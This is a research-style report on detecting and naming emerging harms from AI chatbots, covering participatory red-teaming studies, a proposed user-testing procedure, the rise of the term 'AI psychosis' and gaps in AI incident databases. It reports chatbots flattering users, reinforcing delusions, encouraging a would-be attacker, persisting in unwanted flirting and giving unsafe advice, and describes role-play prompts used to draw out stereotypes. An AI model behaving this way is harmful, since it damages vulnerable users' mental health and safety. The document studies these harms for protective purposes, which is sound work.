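Users have often found faults that professional testers missed. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) collects 96 cases of people responding to harm from algorithms. In one, Twitter users who suspected racial bias in the site's photo cropping tested it together until the company changed how it used the software. Researchers call this everyday algorithm auditing, and several have since tried to organise it.

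For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) of Microsoft started with almost no list of harms. They held five one-hour online workshops with more than 100 disabled people, while testers and disabled contributors probed several models. Only afterwards did they sort the failures into categories. This produced twelve categories and 175 test prompts, 81 of them ordinary questions with no hostile intent.

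Some of the harmful replies look helpful. One told a blind person who wanted to fry an egg to touch the hot pan. Another, as requested, gave a person who was afraid to leave the house a full list of what could go wrong outside. Four raters, whose experience included disability, judged 525 replies from three older models, with two raters per reply. They found harm in 13.9 per cent of replies to ordinary questions. Two automatic filters designed to detect toxic or hateful text flagged only 1 and 2 per cent of the replies the raters considered harmful.

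The raters disagreed about 143 of the 525 replies, and they agreed on whether a reply was pitying only slightly more often than chance would predict. A fifth person, an experienced red-teamer without a disability, settled the disputes and flagged fewer of the subtle harms than raters with relevant lived experience. This suggests that such experience may help people notice these harms, but the comparison is with only one person.

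Kim, Tanase and Mallon kept a category only if it was visible in a model's output and disabled contributors recognised it as meaningful. This let the contributors reject harms that outsiders had imagined for them. The rule would also exclude a harm that nobody recognises yet, or one that shows only in a user's life, after months of reasonable-looking replies.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 South Koreans who had studied at universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans look down on these universities, and participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express the stereotype about people who studied there. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some districts hire only graduates of prestigious universities. He asked a chatbot to play one of these parents, first interviewing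 a tutor and then gossiping about the tutor to a friend.

The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. The ambiguous ones may be the most useful for finding unnamed harm, because a tester who cannot decide whether a reply broke a rule may have found something the rule does not cover. But the researchers had chosen the stereotype in advance, so they mostly learned how to find better examples of a known harm.

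Testing also changes the testers. In *WeAudit* (2025), members of the public examined AI image generators for bias. Of the 17 who answered a survey four months later, 15 said the session had changed their awareness of how such systems can cause harm, and about half had since looked for problems in other AI systems. The most enthusiastic participants were probably the most likely to answer. Still, if testing teaches people new concepts, they become better testers but less typical users, so a company should bring in newcomers for each round.

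### A procedure for open-ended testing

Most of these sessions lasted an hour or two. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that audits based on researchers' simulated prompts can miss harms that arise from how a particular person uses a personalised system. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points to emerging evidence that the worst effects come from continued interaction, such as a chatbot that keeps flirting after the user has refused. The following procedure is designed for these harms. Its parts have precedents, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

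1. **Recruit people with relevant experience.** For a chatbot that gives personal advice, they might include carers, people going through a separation, and people who have left a controlling partner. Themes from users' posts, such as those in the Reddit study, can suggest whom else to invite. Applicants should not have to explain what has bothered them about AI in the past, because that would select people who already have the words.

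2. **Run conversations over weeks.** Testers use the ordinary app for their own affairs for at least a month. Half of them, chosen at random, get the new version and half the current one, and nobody knows which they have. A third group that uses no chatbot would help to reveal a fault that both versions share.

3. **Record unease before explanation.** Each evening testers answer one question, "Did anything feel off today?", and mark the place in the conversation if there was one. They can add a reason the next day. Once people have written down a reason, they may notice only the incidents that fit it.

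4. **Compare notes in groups.** Five or six testers meet after the organisers have stored their private records. The organiser shows passages that testers have agreed to share and asks who else would have stopped there, without suggesting a name for the problem. Someone should write down the disagreements too.

5. **Turn shared unease into a testable description.** Suppose several testers feel that the chatbot is "like having a fan". The group might propose: "When the user describes a quarrel, the chatbot approves of the user's conduct without asking how the other person saw it." Two people who were not in the group then look for this in 100 conversations from each version. If they agree with each other and find it more often in the new version, the team has something to measure. The testers should then confirm that this was what had bothered them.

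An early suspicion of harm can be useful even if the first explanation is wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how outside testers of ChatGPT's humanlike voice feature in 2024 told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The feature prompted OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 users and follow 981 people for a month. Voice made no difference, but the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

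A panel of this kind will rarely detect severe but uncommon harm. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A panel of 60 ordinary users would have about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one such person. Deliberately exposing people at risk of psychosis to a suspect model would be unethical, so simulated users are better suited to those cases. But simulated users cannot feel uneasy, and OpenAI's tests with them count only violations of its existing policies, so they are a poor way to find a harm that no policy covers.

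### When a vague warning should delay a launch

Testers will sometimes feel uneasy and be unable to say why, even after the group has met. The company then needs a rule for deciding whether to wait. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is right, *H* the harm that waiting would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of the delay. On average, waiting pays when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *H* > *C* / *p*.

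If vague warnings prove right one time in five, waiting pays when the harm avoided exceeds five times the cost of delay.

Suppose a week's delay costs $2 million. The company should wait if that would avoid more than $10 million of harm. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. A fault that seriously affected one in 10,000 of them would affect 80,000 people, so waiting would be justified if preventing the harm is worth more than $125 per person. Preventing a delusional episode is certainly worth that much, though preventing one bad night's sleep might not be.

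*H* includes only harm that the delay would prevent. OpenAI reversed its April update within days because the flattery was so blatant that users protested. A slow harm could go on for months, so a vague warning about one deserves more weight. But if the team has only an even chance of finding and fixing the fault in the time available, the harm at stake has to be ten times the cost.

*C* includes both lost revenue and the improvements, including safety improvements, that users go without during a delay. Some of the users who missed GPT-4o found GPT-5 colder, although outside experts judged GPT-5 safer. A company that held back every model that "felt off" might have kept the more dangerous GPT-4o in service.

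The company can also pay for a short investigation before deciding. Suppose two days of extra testing would detect 80 per cent of real faults but wrongly report a fault in 10 per cent of sound releases. Starting from one in five, the threshold changes as follows.

| Stage | Chance that the warning is right | Wait if the harm avoided exceeds the cost of delay by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Before the investigation | 20% | 5 |
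| The investigation finds a fault | 67% | 1.5 |
| The investigation finds nothing | 5% | 19 |

One in five is an assumption, and each company would have to work out its own figure. It could log every warning before launch and check months later whether the problem appeared. This method leaves out releases the company held back, since their faults never reached users. For those, the company could count a warning as right if the investigation found a fault that matched the testers' unease.

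If one uneasy tester is enough to delay a release, false alarms will be frequent. Suppose that each of 20 testers has a 10 per cent chance of feeling uneasy about a harmless release. At least one will feel uneasy 88 per cent of the time, but five or more will only about 4 per cent of the time. If each tester has a 30 per cent chance of feeling uneasy about a harmful release, a threshold of five would catch it 76 per cent of the time. These figures assume that testers form their impressions independently, which is another reason to collect private records before the group meets.

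The company should set the threshold before anyone sees the results, and someone without a growth target should apply it. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. A manager with that goal has a strong incentive to overestimate the harm of delay and dismiss the testers. OpenAI also has to consider the consequences of being wrong. By the time it retired GPT-4o, it was facing eight lawsuits over suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026).

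### The strain on testers, and who can stand in for users

Red-teaming can harm the people who do it. In the South Korean study, participants' distress rose over the 45 minutes, with a large effect size of 1.08, and their opinion of their own group fell. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions, including a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well, that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from doing a hard task under time pressure. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and some felt empowered by protecting other people.

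To protect participants, Kim, Lim and colleagues excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma, had researchers trained in counselling watch for distress, paid participants in full if they stopped early, and offered a rest, a debriefing and contacts for free counselling. No participant later reported lasting distress. In a test that runs for weeks, the product may harm testers gradually, so the organisers should also agree with each tester on what would end their participation, such as several nights of lost sleep. A friend or relative should be able to alert the organisers.

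A company might ask other people to do some of the testing, to spare those most affected. In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed biased image-search results to 2,179 paid participants. When results for "professor style" or "doctor" showed only men, 69.1 per cent of participants of marginalised genders rated them as harmful, compared with 45.2 per cent of the others. People with friends or relatives of marginalised genders or sexual orientations also tended to rate results as more harmful, and the researchers suggest recruiting such "allies". Race did not follow the same pattern, and participants of marginalised races rated one set of results as less harmful than other participants did. Participants also judged examples that somebody else had found, which is easier than noticing a problem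 unprompted.

Professional testers can sometimes detect a harm on their own. OpenAI's staff noticed the flattery in GPT-4o without being vulnerable users themselves. But testers are less likely to detect a harm that depends on the user's own life. A tester who invents a quarrel with a sister can judge whether the chatbot's advice is fair, but can't observe whether a real user would grow distant from their sister.

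Paying affected people to report on their own use avoids that difficulty, though it still misses people who are too busy, too ill or too distrustful to sign up. The selection process can also leave people out. Kim, Lim and colleagues asked applicants to describe earlier discomfort with the stereotype, which was sensible for their purpose but favoured people who could already explain what was wrong. A company looking for unnamed harm could instead choose at random from applicants who meet the basic criteria, and reserve some places for those who wrote little.

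## Turning a pattern into a category that people can use

Two dozen similar complaints, or a panel of testers who all dislike the same reply, show a pattern but don't yet define a category. Before other people can report the harm, they need a description they recognise, and staff need a rule for deciding which reports fit it. AI governance has few such categories. Metcalf, Moss and Singh (2023) complain in *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms* that discussion revolves around surveillance, bias and opacity, and argue that people can defend themselves only against harms they can collectively articulate. In 2022 the research institute Data & Society held a workshop to widen this vocabulary, starting from how harms appear in people's lives rather than from problems developers know how to fix. But it invited researchers and advocates, who may know affected people well without having been harmed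 themselves.

"AI psychosis" is a term for delusions and related symptoms linked to chatbot use. It has gone through most of the steps that make a category, but the press spread the name before clinicians had agreed on what it meant.

### How affected people build a concept

Fürst (2023) argues in *Closing the Conceptual Gap in Epistemic Injustice* that people who lack a public concept are less helpless than Fricker's account suggests. Anyone who has had an experience and paid attention to it has a phenomenal concept, a way of thinking about the experience in terms of what it feels like. They can use this concept to recognise the feeling when it returns, but they cannot simply pass it on to somebody else.

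They can still describe the experience indirectly, by comparing it with familiar ones and saying what caused it. Neil's sister did this when she compared his texts to letters from the council. If a listener says the same thing has happened to her, the two can start to think of it as what people in their position feel when somebody treats them that way. Fürst wants the group to include both the feeling and its cause. For example, "He tried to kiss me" leaves out the threat, so an outsider can call it flirting.

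The group then needs a concept that people who have never had the experience can learn. Fürst quotes Karen Sauvigné, who remembered eight people in an office at Cornell trying out words for their posters. They rejected "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job" because they wanted to cover subtle as well as blatant behaviour. Rejected words can still help, as "exploitation" does by drawing attention to the harasser's power. Sauvigné remembered everyone agreeing instantly on "harassment", although the group's press release of April 1975 still mixed several terms.

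Sometimes people can extend an existing concept to cover a new pattern. "Bullying" once referred mainly to behavior among schoolchildren, and applying it to workplaces helped because people already took bullying seriously.

An organiser who brings affected people together should expect them to doubt themselves. They and their listeners may take their difficulty in explaining the experience as a sign that nothing happened. It helps to write down several people's accounts first, then a description that all of them accept, and only then to discuss what to call the experience. Fürst thinks victims should not have to do all this alone. Outsiders can partly understand an experience by comparing it with similar ones of their own, and they can pay for the meetings.

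### How "AI psychosis" got its name

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. *Chatbots and delusions* acknowledges that this was speculation at the time. By July 2025 he had enough reports to submit a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025), subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases".

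The name spread between those two editorials. In June 2025 the news site Futurism described "what's being called 'ChatGPT psychosis'" in *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"*. One man had asked ChatGPT for help with a gardening and construction project. Within about twelve weeks he believed he had created a sentient AI and "broken" mathematics and physics. He lost his job, stopped sleeping, and ended up in a psychiatric hospital. His wife said that nobody knew who knew what to do.

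The families lacked a category that a doctor, a company or a helpline would recognise. They were not silent in Fricker's sense, because they could describe in detail what they saw. When Futurism asked OpenAI what relatives should do, the company had no recommendation.

The dates below make it possible to estimate the delay.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | A chatbot encourages a British teenager who breaks into Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen |
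| August 2023 | Østergaard publishes his hypothesis |
| By May 2024 | Four patients show symptoms that researchers in Tennessee will later classify as AI psychosis |
| March 2025 | A mother complains to the Federal Trade Commission about her son's "delusional breakdown" |
| 20 May 2025 | Date of an OECD database entry with "psychosis" in its title |
| June 2025 | Futurism reports the term "ChatGPT psychosis" |
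| 27 October 2025 | Date of an AI Incident Database entry that uses "psychosis" in its own description |

The earliest Tennessee patients came at least a year before the OECD entry, *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025), and the Windsor Castle case came more than three years before it. The databases compile their entries largely from news stories, so they followed quickly once journalists began covering the problem. Most of the delay therefore came before the press coverage, when such databases had nothing to collect.

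The AI Incident Database, another public collection, has an entry dated 13 June 2025 called *Chatbots Allegedly Reinforced Delusional Thinking in Several Reported Users*, which covers reports from March to June. Its description mentions delusional beliefs and involuntary psychiatric commitments but not psychosis. Software classified the entry under "Overreliance and unsafe use". An entry's date does not show when editors wrote it, but they probably logged this one by the end of July, because its number comes before those that Atherton (2025) lists for August to October in *AI Incident Roundup*.

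### What clinicians dislike about the name

John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston who specialises in psychosis, read the news stories and expected a wave of patients that never came. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he objects that people now apply the label whenever AI is involved, which obscures the patients for whom a chatbot may have been the trigger. An OECD entry from August 2025 is nevertheless titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises*. It is based on at least 12 hospitalisations reported by psychiatrists, notably Keith Sakata in San Francisco. Twelve patients may well seem like a wave to the doctors who treat them and still be too few for most hospitals to notice.

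Torous and two colleagues propose replacing the single label with four roles that a chatbot can play.

| Role | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Catalyst | Triggers symptoms in somebody with no history of psychosis |
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms that the person already had |
| Co-author | Develops a story with the user that encourages risky action, as in the Windsor Castle case |
| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about, for example when a user believes it has supernatural powers |

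Torous thinks the catalyst role is very rare. He would like doctors to ask whether the AI was the catalyst, rather than whether a case "is AI psychosis." The roles can overlap. If a man believes his chatbot is a goddess and stays up all night talking to it, the chatbot is both the object of his delusion and an amplifier of it.

The word "psychosis" is also a problem because it normally covers hallucinations and disorganised speech as well as delusions, which are false beliefs held despite contrary evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the term "AI delusions", which names a symptom, not a diagnosis. Hudon and Stip (2025) keep "AI psychosis", but only as a descriptive label. Researchers in London prefer "AI-associated psychosis" as a provisional name, according to Pixel Magazine's *Psiquiatras discutem se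 a “psicose de IA” é um diagnóstico real* (2026).

The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre, by contrast, told Futurism that "psychosis" was accurate for the cases it had shown him, though he stressed the delusions. He and his colleagues then used the term "AI-associated psychosis" for one of their own patients in *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025).

A psychiatric term also directs attention to the patient, which a company may find convenient. Microsoft's Copilot told a man with schizophrenia that it loved him. His friend complained to Futurism that others just assume he was "sick in the head" and overlook the damage AI did. The newsletter Transformer notes that OpenAI gave at least half a dozen news stories the same statement, about reducing the ways ChatGPT might "reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior". The word "existing" implies that the trouble began with the user.

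### A case definition with three levels

A case definition lets people count cases before they agree on a name. Public health investigators often classify cases as suspected, probable or confirmed, so they can start counting early without treating every report as equally certain. The following draft definition uses the same three levels for AI-associated delusions.

| Level | What the record must contain |
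|---|---|
| Suspected | The user, or someone who knows them, describes a new or stronger false belief that the user would not give up, during a period of frequent chatbot use |
| Probable | As above, plus messages in which the chatbot supported or developed the belief, and a serious effect on the person's sleep, work, money or relationships |
| Confirmed | As above, plus a clinician's finding that the belief was a delusion, and a check of the dates, drug use, physical illness and psychiatric history |

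"Confirmed" means that the episode happened and that the chatbot took part in it, not that the chatbot caused it. Staff should record Torous's roles in a separate field that allows "unknown" and more than one answer. The definition should also exclude delusions about AI in people who were not using a chatbot.

The man with the gardening project would be a suspected case if his wife's account were the only evidence. His chat log could make him a probable case, and his hospital records could make him a confirmed one. He had no history of psychosis, so the chatbot looks like a catalyst. But Torous warns that news stories often leave out a family history of schizophrenia, so the chatbot's role should stay "unknown" until somebody has asked about his family history.

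Each criterion has to separate cases from everything else. Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, and found signs of sycophancy in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages. This finding doesn't justify putting sycophancy into the definition, because the study had no comparison group and chatbots also flatter people who never develop a delusion.

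Organisations should publish the counts for all three levels. If they published only confirmed cases, they would leave out everybody who could not afford a psychiatrist or refused to see one.

### Do independent readers agree?

At least two people should apply a definition separately to the same reports before it is used. The percentage of reports on which they agree is a poor measure when cases are rare. Suppose two readers each mark 10 of 100 reports as cases, but only five of those are the same. They agree on 90% of the reports but disagree on 10 of the 15 that at least one of them marked.

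Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two readers who each marked 10 per cent at random would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Moore and colleagues show how much work it takes to reach a reasonable score. They began with 53 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. Over three rounds of annotation, they rewrote the codes after studying messages on which human coders and a language model disagreed. They ended with 28 codes, each with examples of messages that fit and messages that do not. The human coders then agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.61 (using a version for more than two people), and the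 model agreed with them at 0.57. The researchers call this good, but many messages remain in dispute.

Readers who share a misconception will also agree with each other. Many of the 19 participants came through the Human Line Project support group, but they supplied chat logs and did not write the codes. A team that wants a category people can use should also show the draft to some of those people and ask which of their experiences it leaves out.

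### Re-reading old records

Two hospital studies have since gone back and coded patients' records. Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026) describes how Østergaard's team in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for chatbot names, including misspellings. The team found 181 notes that mentioned a chatbot. According to Moore and colleagues, 38 patients had indicated that a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

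The other team, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". The team's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, reports that three people read the notes and sorted 73 patients with psychosis into three groups. They rated 28 as having AI psychosis. Another 17 had used AI without apparent harm, and 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using it.

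Including that last group, by counting everyone with psychosis and a mention of AI in their notes, would have made the total 2.6 times too high. But "no record of using it" may only mean that the doctor did not ask, so a few of those 28 might belong in the first group.

Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the 28 cases came from 215,712 mental health patients, or about 1.3 in 10,000. The Danish figure works out higher, at about 7 in 10,000, partly because the Danish team also counted patients whose self-harm or eating disorder had worsened. At Vanderbilt, the chatbot was an amplifier in 64 per cent of cases, the object of the delusion in 21 per cent, and rarely a catalyst. This supports Torous, although the raters used a system that nobody has clinically validated.

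Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about one a month, compared with one every four months before. The researchers connect the rise with that model's sycophancy. But far more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors who had read about AI psychosis in 2025 were more likely to ask about chatbots and write down the answer. A fairer test would use hospitals that had asked every patient the same question about chatbots throughout, if any exist.

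### Where to publish the term

A frightened wife is more likely to find a definition through a search engine, a support group, a helpline or the chatbot's own help pages than in a medical journal. Emergency departments need the definition too. Torous says that patients do not arrive saying that AI caused their illness, and Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, advises psychiatrists to ask routinely how people use AI.

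Users and their relatives may need different wording. As in a survey, a user who rejects the label may still recognise a description of events, such as "The chatbot says I have discovered something that experts missed, and I am sleeping less because of it." The publisher can test both versions on people who have recovered, relatives, and ordinary heavy users. If most of the heavy users recognise themselves, the wording is too broad.

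### Four ways a name can go wrong

The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of concepts of harm, such as trauma and bullying, to cover milder events and new kinds of events. Some widening is an improvement, as when "sexual harassment" came to include hostile co-workers. Widening becomes a problem when people can no longer use the term to tell cases apart, which is Torous's complaint about "AI psychosis".

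A name can also change the people it describes. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. People learn how others classify them and begin to think or behave differently, until the classification needs revising. The change may help them. Fürst points out that a woman who learns that her experience was sexual harassment, and against the law, may feel angrier and also more justified in her anger. But if patients learn from the news what AI psychosis is supposed to be like, they may emphasise the symptoms they have read about and leave out the rest.

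Sometimes a name fits only the people whose cases were easiest to notice. "AI psychosis" suits the dramatic stories of prophets and secret discoveries that journalists reported, but it does not cover the Danish patients whose eating disorders got worse. Even a careful study can reinforce this selection of cases. Moore and colleagues had to set aside eight logs that were not in English, were hard to read, or showed no delusions.

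Institutions can also adopt a term and make it useless. Kok's *The Epistemic Fata Morgana*, named after a type of mirage, describes a concept that a marginalised group created and an institution displays prominently, although people who need it can hardly use it. Her example is sexual harassment in universities, which policies condemn. People who complained told the scholar Sara Ahmed that the procedures were exhausting and obscure, and one called them "window dressing". Kok adds that only textbook cases tend to get through these procedures, so ordinary ones stop seeming to count. Here the word appears to keep its meaning. Podosky's *Rethinking Epistemic Appropriation* (2021) deals with a more visible failure, in which a dominant group changes the meaning of a term such as "woke", which Black Americans used for being alert to injustice.

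An AI company could unintentionally create a misleading impression of safety by adding "AI-associated psychosis" to its complaints form, requiring a diagnosis before anyone can choose it, and then citing the low number of complaints as evidence that its product is safe.

| What goes wrong | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The term widens until it means little | A growing share of reports under the term fail the case definition | Check a random sample every year, and give the reports that fail a category of their own |
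| The term changes people's accounts | New reports repeat the published wording and vary less than old ones | Take the account before showing the term, and compare it with accounts from before publication |
| The term fits the loudest group | Nearly all cases involve one language, one product or one type of person | Invite people from the missing groups to revise the definition |
| An institution adopts the term but blocks its use | Policies mention the term often, but few complaints under it succeed | Publish how many complaints arrive and succeed, and let outsiders re-read rejected ones |

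No warning sign is proof. Complaints may fail because they are weak, and cases may cluster around one product because that product is worse.

### Naming early or waiting

The experience of the families in the Futurism article is the best argument for naming a harm early. Each family was dealing with it alone, and a name, even a clumsy one, gave them something to search for and gave researchers a reason to open old files. Waiting for proof of the cause would have taken years. Pierre's group in San Francisco and researchers at Stanford have planned a study comparing patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

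The argument for waiting is that a name can imply the wrong cause, as "repetition strain injury" arguably did, and that this can hurt patients. Torous describes a person in the early stages of schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness, but a family that has read about AI psychosis might take it away, see some improvement, and put off treatment.

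A provisional, purely descriptive name avoids part of this dilemma. "AI-associated" means only that two things occurred together. But readers may not notice the distinction. Psychiatric News began its report on the Vanderbilt study by calling the condition "AI-induced psychosis", although the researchers had counted any psychosis linked with chatbot use and had rarely found that a chatbot started it. If a specialist publication misses the distinction, newspapers and families will too.

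Descriptive names can also be too neutral, leaving out what was wrong with the events they describe, as Fürst's example of the attempted kiss shows. The term "sexual harassment" succeeded partly because people could use it to condemn the behaviour as well as describe it. When the cause of a harm is still in doubt, the description can include the effect on the person, which conveys that the harm is serious without assigning blame.

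It seems better to name a pattern early and make the name easy to change. The publisher can label the name provisional, set a date for reviewing it, and state what evidence would lead to a different one. It should keep the original accounts so that staff can sort them again, and keep the old name as a search term so that people who learned it can still find the category. Changing a name interrupts the statistics and may look to patients like a retreat, so the people affected should take part in the review.

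On these terms, a working name for Neil's problem could be "growing apart while using AI-drafted messages". It is too long for a headline, and "while" leaves the cause open, but his sister would recognise the problem from it.

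## How well current AI incident databases do

A name for a harm, such as "growing apart while using AI-drafted messages", is of little use unless somebody files reports under it. AI incident databases seem like the natural place for these reports because they are public and researchers already use them to count harms. Researchers mostly use the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies).

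### How an event becomes a record

According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the AIID's founders wanted to stop similar incidents from recurring and took the idea for the database partly from the CVE programme, a public catalogue of software security flaws. Volunteers submit published sources, usually news articles, and human editors decide whether each describes a new incident or one already on file. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had made 84 per cent of the 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read.

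*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm. Editors ask whether there was a specific event, whether an identifiable AI system helped to cause it, whether the harm went beyond ordinary inconvenience, and whether at least one source supports the account. The AI need not be the main cause, but the harm must be unlikely to have happened in much the same way without it. Psychological harm counts. The editor then writes a description of about 500 characters and tags the developer, the deployer, the system and the people harmed.

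These questions do not exclude Neil's problem in principle, but he could not submit it without the web address of a published source. He would have to make the trouble with his sister public before an editor could consider it, and editors treat a firsthand social media post as the least preferred kind of source.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, as it stood in September 2025, describes a process that relies on software instead of volunteers. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the groups that concern AI into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories. Another model writes a title, a summary and labels from three of the articles.

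An event counts as an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition does not mention psychological harm by name, but *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the monitor's labels for harm types.

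AIAAIC's curators choose their records directly, as the AIID's editors do. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* that AIAAIC's taxonomy covers harms that technical classifications often miss, including harm to people who never used the system.

| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources | News articles sent in by volunteers | News articles from an aggregator | News, legal and regulatory reports |
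| Who selects | Human editors | Language models | Human curators |
| Size | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) | Over 2,000 incidents |

The AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor include some of the same incidents. In September 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues screened and merged records from all three and found 9,001 separate incidents since 2016. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of these, and the OECD's monitor added 6,129 that neither of the others had.

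### How the harm taxonomies treat psychological harm

Outside groups have added their own classifications to the AIID. The best documented comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, divide harm into tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, and intangible harm, which usually nobody can observe directly. Psychological harm is intangible. In their example, a child sees a violent video, and an onlooker can see the video and the child's tears but not the harm itself, which might occur without any tears.

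Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible from intangible harm because people agree more readily about tangible harm, which makes the data more consistent. This is sensible for statistics, but it puts almost every unnamed harm in the intangible data, which analysts trust less. The common categories in the framework's summary include financial loss, detrimental content and violation of privacy, but not psychological harm. Users of the framework can add categories or choose "Other".

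Human annotation was thorough but slow. According to the AI Incident Database, two CSET annotators independently classified each incident, and CSET did this work only between June 2022 and June 2024. Even basic facts were often missing. In an earlier CSET taxonomy covering 100 incidents, annotators marked 41 as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as "unclear/unknown".

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* instead uses a language model to read the AIID's reports, rate the severity of each incident in ten categories of harm based on CSET's work, and assign a type of risk from MIT's own list. The model can cover the whole database, but it can rate distress only if the journalist wrote about it. MIT's risk types also describe what went wrong more than what the person suffered. The case of someone who had slowly stopped trusting their own judgement would probably come under "overreliance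 and unsafe use", the same label as the AIID's early entry on delusional thinking.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. The right-hand column below shows how each one applies to a harm that has no name.

| Filter | What has to happen | How an unnamed harm can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and somebody can detect it | The person feels uneasy but does not see an injury |
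| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | The person blames themselves, a relative or a bad year |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | Nobody writes anything down, or staff write only "other" |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches somebody who reports it | The complaint stays in the company's files |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | No journalist covers it, so no volunteer or software finds it |
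| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | There is a gradual change but no specific event |

Detection and attribution are close to what Felstiner and colleagues called naming and blaming. An unnamed harm will usually go undetected or unattributed, and the databases control only what they capture and what falls within their scope.

Some invented rates illustrate how the losses compound. If half of the remaining cases of a harm that users can't articulate pass each of the six filters, 1 in 64 reaches the database. If a self-driving car crash has a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter, about 53 per cent of crashes reach it. Were the two equally common, the database would contain 34 crashes for every case of the other harm. A better definition would have a limited effect, because even if the scope filter let every case through, the database would still record only 1 in 32.

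Mengesha and colleagues give an example of a harm that incident databases are unlikely to include. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to bring a case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model "without the pattern ever being formally named".

Incident databases can miss most cases of a harm even when it has a familiar name. The same researchers looked for cases in the United States in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or suicide, or failed to discourage it. They found 85 matching records for 2024 and 2025 in the OECD's monitor, but only four individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories. Using figures from OpenAI and other public sources, they estimated that about 6.4 million conversations in those two years had included such a response. Most of those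 conversations presumably did not end in injury, and the estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. But the gap is so wide that the number of records is almost useless for estimating the number of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that surveys and data from companies are needed to track harms this private.

### 1,331 incidents and no child's own account

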